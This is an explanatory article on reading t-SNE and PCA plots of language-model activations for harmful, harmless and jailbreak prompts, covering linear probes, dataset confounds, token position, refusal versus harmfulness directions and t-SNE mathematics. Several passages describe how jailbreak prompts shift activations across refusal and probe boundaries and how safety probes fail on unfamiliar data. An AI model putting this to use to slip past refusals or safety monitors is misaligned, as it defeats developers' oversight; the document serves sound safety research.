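# Using t-SNE plots to show how a language model separates harmful from harmless prompts, and why boundaries read from them can mislead

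## Prompts as points, and three things called a boundary

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers who release one as an assistant usually train it to refuse some requests, such as for help covering up a crime, and to answer the rest. Safety researchers want to see that distinction inside the model as well as in its answers. They often run a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the numbers it computes for each prompt, reduce those numbers to two, and plot each prompt as a coloured dot. The harmful dots often gather in one part of the plot and the harmless dots in another, and the gap between them is easy to mistake for the model's boundary. Many researchers also plot jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests rewritten so that the model answers them, to see where those dots land.

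One method for the reduction is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which is older and simpler. It is easy to read too much into either kind of plot, because a boundary in the plot, a boundary in the model's internal numbers and a boundary in its behaviour are different things.

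### From a prompt to an activation

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token averages about 3.9 characters of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, every list picks up information from other positions in the text, and a small network then processes it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model of a common size, with eight billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In such a model, a 14-token question produces 448 activations, or about 1.8 million numbers.

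Most studies keep one activation per prompt, usually the one at the last token. Each position can draw only on its own token and those before it, so only the last position has access to the entire input, as Kulumba and colleagues point out. The model also uses this position to compute the next token, which is the first token of a refusal or an answer. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, chose the last token at the top layer because "intuitively" it gathers how the model understands the query and how it will respond. Keeping one activation also makes prompts of different lengths comparable, since each yields a single list of numbers of the same size, as Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) mention in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*.

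That list can serve as a set of coordinates. Each prompt becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the activation space, and the Pythagorean theorem gives the distance between any two prompts. Nobody can picture such a space, and a plot of any two coordinates would ignore the other 4,094. Larger models have longer lists and more layers to choose from. Llama 3 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation and 80 layers, and Llama 3 405B has 16,384 numbers per activation and 126 layers.

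### PCA and the linear probe

PCA replaces the original coordinates with a few new ones, each of them a weighted sum of all the old ones:

z = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

Here x₁ to x₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in one activation and the u's are weights, which PCA scales so that their squares add up to one. For the first component, PCA picks the weights that make z vary as much as possible from prompt to prompt. *Solving the many-variables problem in MICE with principal component regression* defines the second component as the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first. A PCA plot shows the first component on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Because the weights are fixed once PCA has found them, a researcher can compute them on one set of prompts and then place other prompts on the same axes.

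PCA doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless". It finds the directions in which the points vary most, so harmfulness will show on the plot only if it is one of the main ways in which those particular prompts differ. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, where it was one of them, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) ran PCA on 200 prompts in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The first component carried 46% of the variance and the second 4%, and most of that variance was between the harmful and harmless groups. This is a large share for two of 4,096 axes, but the plot still leaves out half of the variation among the prompts.

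A linear probe starts from the labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name for a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a finished layer without changing the model, and they compared it to a thermometer. With two classes, the probe computes a score from an activation x:

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

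Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts get positive scores and harmless prompts negative ones, as far as possible. A function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 turns the score into a probability, and the probability is exactly one half where

w·x + b = 0.

In two dimensions this equation describes a straight line, in three a flat plane, and in 4,096 a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions called a hyperplane. The list w, treated as a vector, is perpendicular to this surface. Dividing a prompt's score by the length of w gives the prompt's distance from the surface, and the sign shows which side it is on. Some researchers train more complex probes, whose surfaces can curve. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses a six-layer network that reads the last-token activation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

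Probes tend to do very well at this task. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a small neural network at every layer of several models, using 500 malicious and normal questions and holding back 30% for testing. Accuracy was close to chance on the numbers that enter the first layer but above 95% a few layers later. It was about as high in models without safety training.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what anyone concludes from presence alone. Probes can also miss a signal that controls the model's output. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model that switches from English to French when a certain three-word Latin phrase appears in the prompt. Probes they had trained to tell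 French from English classified the activation as English through most of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch.

### A typical figure

A figure by Lin and colleagues is typical of these plots. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from the set that Zheng and colleagues had generated, and computed the PCA axes from those 200 alone. On the same axes they plotted 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, along with rewritten versions coloured by whether they got the model to answer. On the three Llama models they tested, the harmful and harmless prompts form two well-separated clouds. The original AdvBench requests sit nearer the harmful cloud. The rewritten ones stretch from there towards the harmless cloud, and those that worked are on average farther in that direction than those that failed.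 On a fourth model, Google's Gemma-7b, the two clouds are much less distinct, and the difference between the groups accounts for only 8% of the variance in the full activation space. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training.

The position of the jailbreak prompts varies a good deal between studies. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used t-SNE on a Llama 3.1 model. At layer 4, harmful and harmless prompts were mixed together and jailbreak prompts formed their own clusters. In deeper layers, the jailbreak prompts lay between the harmful and harmless clouds. *HSF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used PCA on a Llama 2 model and found the jailbreak prompts closer to the harmful cloud.

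Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, suspected that small samples caused such disagreements. With the 100 prompts of each type that an earlier study had used, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreak prompts fell on the harmless side. When they raised the harmful and harmless samples to 5,000, a straight line no longer separated the two, and half of the jailbreak prompts aligned with the harmful ones. A cloud's position on one plot therefore depends partly on which prompts were plotted and how many.

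### Three meanings of "boundary"

The most visible of the three is the drawn boundary, a line that someone has drawn or fitted on the two-dimensional plot. Usually a classifier has produced the line from the labels. Sometimes a paper describes a boundary without drawing one, as when *LASA* (2026) reports a "noticeable boundary between harmful and benign queries" on a t-SNE map. The position of a drawn boundary depends on everything that went into the plot, including the choice of prompts and the dimensionality-reduction method.

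The probe boundary is the surface w·x + b = 0, or a curved surface if the probe is nonlinear. It lies in activation space and depends on all 4,096 numbers, so nobody can see it directly. An ordinary plot may not show it either. *NeuroBreak* (2025) warns that PCA and t-SNE are not guaranteed to show safety-relevant structure in two dimensions.

Only the third boundary, the behavioural one, describes what the model does. It separates the prompts the model refuses from those it answers, and we can find it only by letting the model respond. It is a little blurred, because a model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Zheng and colleagues therefore sampled 20 responses to each prompt and used the refusal rate. They then fitted two lines on the same PCA plot, one from the harmfulness labels and one from the refusal rates.

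The response counts in the same paper show how much harmfulness and refusal can differ. Llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful queries and refused 4% of the harmless ones, so for that model "harmful" and "refused" describe nearly the same dots, and a plot could not show which of the two a boundary reflects. But openchat-3.5 complied with 67% of the harmful queries, and one of the Mistral models with 65%. Zheng and colleagues still report that harmful and harmless queries can be largely distinguished in the activations of the models they tested. If a line were drawn between the two clouds for openchat-3.5, most of the dots on the harmful side, where a reader expects refusals, would therefore be requests the model answered.

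In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues deliberately looked at harmful prompts that the model had accepted and harmless prompts that it had refused. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's request, so "the last token" can mean the last token of the request or of the whole input. The accepted harmful prompts lay closer to the other harmful prompts at the end of the request, but closer to the accepted harmless prompts at the end of the whole input. The same prompts group by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second, so readers can't tell which grouping a plot shows if its caption mentions only "the model's boundary".

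Qian and colleagues' PCA plots show how these meanings can be confused. The researchers used standard classifiers to fit dashed lines to the plots, and the caption calls the lines "decision boundaries that the model learned". But the classifiers learned them, from each query's two plot coordinates and the harmfulness labels the researchers supplied. The language model may have something similar inside it, but the dashed lines are not evidence of that.

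Researchers also disagree about the boundary's shape. Gao and colleagues picture a closed "safety boundary" around the harmful cloud, while most others picture a line between harmful and harmless prompts. To test their idea, Gao and colleagues pushed the activations of harmful prompts in random directions and measured how often the model's defences held. With no push, the defences held more than 99% of the time. The rate fell as the distance grew, and at the first layer it fell most steeply between 10 and 20 units, which they took as a sign of an edge. If they are right, a jailbreak prompt can leave the harmful region in any direction and need not end up near the harmless prompts.

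The crossing fraction is the share of jailbreak prompts that fall on the harmless side of a stated boundary. Suppose that out of 100 jailbreak prompts, 70 lie beyond the line on the plot, a probe on the full activations classifies 40 as harmless, and the model answers 55. Each of these gives a crossing fraction, so a report of "70% crossed" means little unless the boundary is specified. For the behavioural boundary, the crossing fraction is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. This figure is uninformative if the prompts were chosen because they succeeded. Gao and colleagues plotted jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, so every one of them had crossed the behavioural boundary before the plot was made.

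### How the plots spread

Barez and colleagues trace the practice of plotting a network's internal states to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Plots comparing harmful and harmless prompts became common in 2024. Zheng and colleagues published PCA plots in January, and Lin and colleagues reused their prompts and procedure in June. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), published the same month, includes PCA plots for Vicuna, Qwen and MPT models. Shen and colleagues published t-SNE plots in October. In December, Gao and colleagues used multidimensional scaling instead. They rejected PCA because it assumes that a straight line can separate the groups, and t-SNE because it distorts the overall arrangement.

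Researchers have since applied the practice to newer models. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) plots 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts with PCA and adds arrows showing the direction in which an attack shifts each group. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that the two groups were only weakly separated at the start of the reasoning and much more distinct at the start of the final answer.

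Readers and authors often conclude from such figures that the model "knows" which requests are harmful. Zheng and colleagues write that models are "naturally capable" of telling the two kinds apart, and Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that models learn ethical concepts before any safety training. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) shows a similar t-SNE plot, with harmful and safe prompts well apart at every layer, but warns that the model may be relying on shallow shortcut features without deeper reasoning about harm.

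The other conclusion is that attacks work by moving a prompt across the line. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that moving a harmful prompt's activation towards the harmless cloud makes the model more likely to answer. Shen and colleagues interpret their t-SNE maps in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues concluded instead that, in at least some attacks, the model still represents the prompt as harmful but no longer refuses it.

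## Choosing the prompts, the layer and the token

Both conclusions assume that the two clouds differ because one set of prompts is harmful and the other is not. But researchers usually take the harmful prompts from one dataset and the harmless prompts from another, and the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, AdvBench contains instructions, while Natural Questions, which some studies use as the harmless prompts, contains factual questions. A model's activations reflect grammar, length, punctuation and topic as well as harm, so the activations for two such datasets would probably form two clouds before t-SNE is applied, even if every prompt in both were harmless.

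### Probes that fail on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes detect harm or something that tends to accompany it. They used seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and, like several of the plotting studies, took the activation at the last token of the last layer. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that puts the widest possible margin between its boundary and the training points. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy on the 20% of prompts held back for testing was above 98% for every model and every pair of datasets.

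Probes can be much less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on BeaverTailsEval, a set of harmful questions, and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. It was 99.5% accurate on held-back prompts from those two sets but only 29.0% accurate on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so the probe classified 71% of the harmful requests as harmless, which is worse than random guessing. A probe for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, trained with a different harmful set, classified only 0.5% of HarmBench requests as harmful.

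The Llama-3.1-8B probe still flagged harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. It flagged 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, compared with 14% of those in Dolly, a second harmless dataset. Some of the signal carried over to the new data, but the boundary was in the wrong place for it.

Wang and colleagues then compared their probes with a much cruder method, a naive Bayes classifier that counts words. It never touches the language model. From the training prompts it estimates how common each word is on either side, and it scores a new prompt by adding up the evidence from its words:

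score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ n(w) · log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless))

Here n(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the prompt, and P(w | harmful) is that word's share of all the words in the harmful training prompts. The classifier labels a prompt harmful if its score is positive. If "write" makes up 4% of the words in the harmful set and 0.5% in the harmless set, each "write" in a new prompt adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the score, whatever the prompt asks the model to write. Versions of this classifier that counted single words or short sequences of words reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00 on familiar data, mostly above 0.95.

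This comparison alone is weak evidence against the probes. Harmful and harmless requests are about different things, so they contain different words, and two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. The comparison does show that the task was so easy that a high score is little evidence of how a classifier reached it.

A second experiment separated harm from sentence form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". If a probe detects harm, it should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the form. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in both experiments.

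| Training data | Test data | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | Held-back prompts from both | Both | 99.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | Dolly | Harmless | 86.0% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | AdvBench | Harmful | 41.7% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | HarmBench | Harmful | 29.0% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Original prompts | Both | 99.5% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Cleaned AdvBench | Harmless | 20.6% |
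| AdvBench and Alpaca | Cleaned and paraphrased AdvBench | Harmless | 96.0% |

The probe classified about 79% of the cleaned prompts as harmful, though they asked for nothing harmful. Changing the form of these prompts removed nearly all of the errors. Across three models and four harmful datasets, accuracy on cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37%. Individual words also had an effect. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts with alarming words in the XSTest test set, such as "How to kill a Python process".

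These results show which cue the probes picked up, but they don't show that the activations lack information about harm. The training data contained no harmless prompts in AdvBench's sentence form, so a probe could rely on that form without losing accuracy on the training data. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of each dataset.

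### Why a plot of the same data has the same fault

PCA and t-SNE plots can have this problem too, even though neither method uses the labels. If all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, colouring the dots by label also colours them by dataset. Prompts of similar form tend to have similar activations, so t-SNE will tend to place them together for that reason alone.

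Wang and colleagues checked this with PCA plots for three models. If harmfulness had separated the clouds, the cleaned prompts, which GPT-4o had made from malicious ones, should have moved to the harmless side. Instead, they stayed with the malicious originals, and prompts from unfamiliar datasets formed their own clusters. A two-dimensional plot could still hide a difference along another direction, but readers who interpret the visible gap as harmfulness are relying only on the two plotted dimensions.

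### More varied training data

Probes sometimes still work on new datasets. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts from the training data of SafeSwitch, an existing system for monitoring models. On three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the probes detected over 99% of AdvBench prompts and 96% to 100% of HarmBench prompts. They also wrongly flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so alarming words may still have influenced their results.

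*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) is the most direct reply to Wang and colleagues. David and Fomin used 13 datasets of ordinary chat, harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and prompt injections (texts that try to override an assistant's instructions). They repeatedly trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.809 on HarmBench and 0.983 on AdvBench.

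These figures are compatible with an accuracy of 29% because AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, regardless of where the boundary is set. Suppose that a probe gives every HarmBench prompt a score of −1 and every harmless prompt a score of −3. With the boundary at zero, its accuracy on HarmBench is 0%, but its AUROC is 1 because every harmful prompt still ranks above every harmless one. The boundary also matters in David and Fomin's results. When they set it so that only 1% of harmless prompts were flagged as harmful, the same Llama probe caught 24% of HarmBench and 78% of AdvBench.

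To improve the probe, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They then read the activation at the end of that instruction. On Llama this raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.809 to 0.911. The average gain over nine datasets was about 0.04 on Llama, 0.03 on Gemma and less than 0.01 on Qwen, where the probe already did well. Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much on Llama and Gemma, so alarming words in the instruction can't explain the gain. But when the boundary was set to allow 1% false alarms, the A/B version caught only 4.5% of HarmBench prompts on Llama, against 45% for the version that named the real classes.

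This answers only part of the criticism. A probe trained on varied data ranks prompts well on datasets it has not seen. But David and Fomin point out that their instruction is a pattern of the kind Wang and colleagues warned about, and they make "no claim that the probe reads ground-truth harmfulness". Their harmless prompts also came from collections of ordinary chat and instructions, which are easy to tell from attacks. The typical plot uses one harmful and one harmless dataset, so it lacks the variety that made these probes better.

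The added instruction also changed the t-SNE map. On Gemma-4-12B, malicious and benign prompts interleave without it and separate with it. A probe on the activations behind the first map had an AUROC of at least 0.83 on every dataset, but a reader who saw only that map might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. David and Fomin call the map "illustrative" and rely on a numerical test. They took the difference between the average malicious and the average benign activation, leaving out one source of attacks, and checked how well that direction separated the missing source from benign prompts. The AUROC on this test rose from 0.74 to about 0.93 with any added text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean.

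### Changing only the harmless prompts

In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (June 2026), Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues showed, without using t-SNE, how much can depend on the choice of harmless prompts. At each token of a prompt, they used an intermediate layer to estimate how uncertain the model was about the next token. They scored each prompt by the share of steps at which this uncertainty moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

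The score worked well when the harmless prompts came from UltraChat, which consists mostly of routine requests to an assistant, and from WildJailbreak. Its average AUROC against three harmful datasets was 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. With the same models, layers and harmful datasets, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful requests in style. All three are below 0.5, so the score tended to rank these harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

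The JailbreakBench prompts include a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and one for advice on approaching the immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. A few of the labels are debatable. One prompt labelled harmless asks for an email that prompts a user for their login credentials, which a model could reasonably represent as harmful. But a few doubtful labels can't account for such a large drop. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their score captures how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful.

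A t-SNE map of AdvBench and UltraChat compares harmful requests with everyday chat, as the uncertainty trend does, although the trend depends on prompt length in ways that a last-token activation may not. Adding JailbreakBench's harmless prompts in a third colour would make the map more informative. If those prompts fall among the harmful requests, topic or phrasing probably accounts for much of the gap between AdvBench and UltraChat.

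### Early separation and "shallow" safety

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* bases a claim about refusals on the layer at which harmful and harmless prompts separate. The researchers used 500 prompts of each kind and trained probes on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other positions in the text. The probes told harmful from harmless prompts with nearly 100% accuracy at every layer, in line with the paper's t-SNE map, which shows a single head. For comparison, probes trained to tell right from wrong answers to common-sense questions stayed near 50% for the first 11 layers and only later rose above 60%. The paper infers that the model can spot harmful prompts without reasoning about them, and that the model's refusals are therefore shallow and easy to get around.

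The two tasks differ in their data as well as in the reasoning they require. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Natural Questions, so the two classes differed in source and sentence form. In the common-sense task, both classes came from one dataset, and every item was a question followed by "The answer to this question is" and a right or wrong answer. Sentence form could therefore help a probe separate the classes in the first task but not in the second. We would expect this design to produce early separation only in the first task, however the model decides what to refuse.

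Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the form of the prompts is enough to separate harmful from harmless ones. Probes they trained on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 97.9% accurate on familiar data, almost as high as at the last layer, but 23.3% accurate on AdvBench, which was new to the probes. Accuracy on AdvBench was 31.7% at the middle layer and 41.7% at the last, so no layer came close to making up for the choice of data.

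*Alignment-Weighted DPO* also reports evidence that doesn't depend on the map. The researchers disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose probes had done best on the common-sense task. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on that task fell from 41% to 24%, while the share of its responses judged safe barely changed, from 100% to 99.6%. This supports the claim that refusing plainly harmful requests doesn't rely on those heads. But another model, Llama Guard, judged only whether each response was safe, so a garbled or irrelevant response would also have counted as safe. Recognizing a harmful request also may not require the same heads as answering a common-sense question, and a model could quickly gain a good understanding of why a request is harmful.

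A fairer test would use harmful and harmless prompts with the same sentence form and look for the first layer at which a probe beats a classifier based on word counts. If the probe did so in the earliest layers, the case for shallow safety would be much stronger.

### What the last token carries

The choice of token raises a different problem, since even with perfect data a plot can show refusal where the reader expects harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last token of the whole input. They chose these two positions because models refused harmful requests much less often when the marker tokens after the request were removed, even though the request itself was unchanged. This suggested that the refusal forms at least partly at the markers.

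The first test measured whether wrongly accepted and wrongly refused prompts lay closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster, both at the end of the request and at neighbouring tokens. The end of the request was the only position where, in every model tested, accepted harmful prompts lay closer to the harmful cluster and refused harmless prompts lay closer to the harmless one.

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise an objection to this test. The activation at the end of the whole input may represent harmfulness too, but the model may have misclassified some prompts. An accepted harmful prompt would then lie among the harmless ones because the model had classified it as harmless, and the clusters would look the same.

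To rule this out, they changed the activations and observed how the model responded. They computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request, and a refusal direction at the end of the whole input. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request made the model refuse it, so they could not distinguish the two directions by refusals alone.

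They therefore devised a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After a harmless request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". With neither direction added, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction had also represented harmfulness, it should have changed the answer to "Certainly" as well.

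The meaning of "refusal" is in some doubt here. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online post pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. This doesn't affect the main result that only one of the two directions changed the model's answer about harm. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two as separable, and proposes training that ties them together.

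So a t-SNE map of activations at the last token of the whole input probably shows mostly which prompts the model is about to refuse, rather than which are harmful. The difference matters most for jailbreak prompts. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the clusters at the last token of the request and tested it on successful jailbreak prompts. For one type of attack on Qwen2, it classified 75% of the prompts as harmful, even though the model had complied with all of them.

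Moving to the end of the request, however, brings back the problem with the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at that position in small models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the final token explained 97% to 99% of the variation among prompts along this direction. In their data, 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word, but only 19% of the harmless ones did. The other requests presumably ended in punctuation, so the direction may have reflected little more than a missing full stop or question mark. Zhao and colleagues used different models, and punctuation would not explain why a model changes its answer to a question about harm, but it could easily produce two cleanly separated clusters on a t-SNE plot.

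Harmful content that is detectable at one token can also be missed at another. Doda's probes caught 95% of plain harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B but only 72% when the same kind of request appeared inside a jailbreak prompt. For 87 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request within the longer text, and in every case the same probe gave a "harmful" reading at that request's tokens. So when a jailbreak prompt lies on the harmless side of a last-token map, its harmful content may still be detectable in the activations at earlier tokens. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless XSTest prompt along with every jailbreak prompt.

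### A worked choice

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers represents harmfulness halfway through, and plans to show the result as a map. She could write matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt differ by only a word or two:

| Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|
| How do I open a stranger's suitcase without the key? | How do I open my own suitcase without the key? |
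| How do I steal a bicycle? | How do I repair a bicycle? |
| How do I steal a car? | How do I steal a scene? |

All six prompts are questions that end in a question mark, and the two prompts in each pair are about equally long, so neither sentence form nor the final token indicates the label. The third pair uses "steal" in a harmless prompt because the second uses it in a harmful one. Otherwise the word would occur only in harmful prompts, and a probe could learn to detect the word instead of the harm.

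For the word-count baseline, she writes 300 pairs, trains a naive Bayes classifier on 210 of them and tests it on the other 90. She keeps partners together so that no test prompt has a near-copy in the training data. Words that both partners share occur equally often on the two sides, so P(w | harmful) and P(w | harmless) are practically the same. The log of their ratio, which is what each word adds to the score, is then about zero, and the classifier has to rely on the swapped words. If the baseline still reaches 90%, the same swaps recur too often and she needs more varied pairs. If it reaches 58% and a probe on the activations reaches 84%, the probe must be using something that the word counts don't capture.

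She should fix the layer in advance, say layer 16, or show the maps for all 32 layers. Publishing only the map with the widest gap would exaggerate the separation. Because her question is about harmfulness, she reads the activation at the last token of the request. If she also wants to study refusal, she can save the activation at the end of the whole input, sample several responses to each prompt, and colour a second map by whether the model refused.

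A researcher who adds jailbreak prompts needs one more control. Jailbreak prompts are usually longer than the original requests and differ from them in form, so they may appear in a different place for that reason alone. Harmless requests rewritten in the same way would show how far the rewriting itself moves a prompt.

The resulting map may well show no separate clouds, even when the probe does well, because the prompts in each pair share nearly all their words and t-SNE may place them side by side. That would mean these prompts differ more in topic than in harmfulness, which she couldn't learn from maps of unmatched datasets. With the made-up figures above, the caption could read: "300 matched pairs, layer 16 of 32, last token of the request; held-out accuracy 84% for the probe and 58% for word counts."

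## Computing the map: how t-SNE works

Once a researcher has one activation per prompt, t-SNE turns the distances between the activations into a map. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) as an improvement on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE). In one example, they mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits, each a list of 784 pixel values, and the ten digits formed almost perfectly separate groups.

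The calculation has two stages. The first gives each pair of prompts an affinity, a number that measures how similar they are in activation space. The second starts with all the dots close together in the plane and gradually moves them until the similarities between dots roughly match the affinities.

### From distances to affinities

For each prompt i, t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on its activation and gives every other prompt j a share that shrinks with distance:

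p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the two activations, σᵢ is the width of the bell curve, and the sum runs over all prompts k other than i. The shares add up to one, so p(j|i) works like the probability of picking j as a random neighbour of i, with a strong preference for near ones. Only the differences between squared distances matter, because adding the same amount to all of them cancels in the fraction.

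Suppose that a prompt has three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and that σ is 1. The three exponentials are exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by this total gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A larger σ spreads the shares more evenly:

| Squared distance | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
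| 4 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The last row measures how many neighbours effectively count. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the shares in bits:

H = −Σ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

If k neighbours split the weight equally and the rest have none, the perplexity is k. With σ = 1 in the example, H is 0.79 and the perplexity is 1.7, because the nearest neighbour has most of the weight and the second has nearly all the rest.

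The analyst chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the program then finds, for each prompt, the σ that produces it. Perplexity always rises with σ, so a binary search works. To reach a perplexity of 2 in the example, the program might first try σ = 1.5, which gives 2.5, too high. It would then try 1.25, which gives 2.2, and 1.125, which gives 1.9. After a few more halvings it would settle near 1.16.

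Prompts in a crowded part of activation space therefore get a small σ, and isolated prompts get a large one. The map loses this information because the plane has no counterpart to σ. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) illustrates the effect with three artificial clusters, some much more tightly packed than others. A PCA plot showed the difference clearly, but the three clusters looked basically the same on the t-SNE map.

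The two affinities within a pair usually differ. A prompt on the edge of the data may have j as its nearest neighbour while j has dozens of nearer ones. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of prompts, n, so that the affinities of all pairs add up to one:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Averaging also helps determine where outliers go on the map. Other prompts may give an outlier almost no share, but its own shares still add up to one, so its total affinity is always above 1/(2n). Without averaging, as van der Maaten and Hinton explain, an outlier's position would hardly affect how well the map fits the affinities, so it could be almost anywhere. The drawback is that a prompt unlike all the others still attaches to some of them.

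### Moving the dots

In the plane, t-SNE computes the similarity of two dots from their positions yᵢ and yⱼ with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (the sum of w over all pairs)

It then adjusts the positions to make the q's resemble the p's. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of numbers are identical:

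C = Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This measure penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing distant prompts close together. If a pair has p = 0.01 but q = 0.001, near neighbours are far apart on the map, and the pair adds 0.023 to the total. If the values are swapped, distant prompts are close together on the map, and the pair's own term is −0.002. This second mistake is penalised only indirectly, because the q's must add up to one, so assigning too much similarity to a distant pair leaves less for true neighbours. A t-SNE map is therefore better at keeping near neighbours together than at keeping distant prompts apart.

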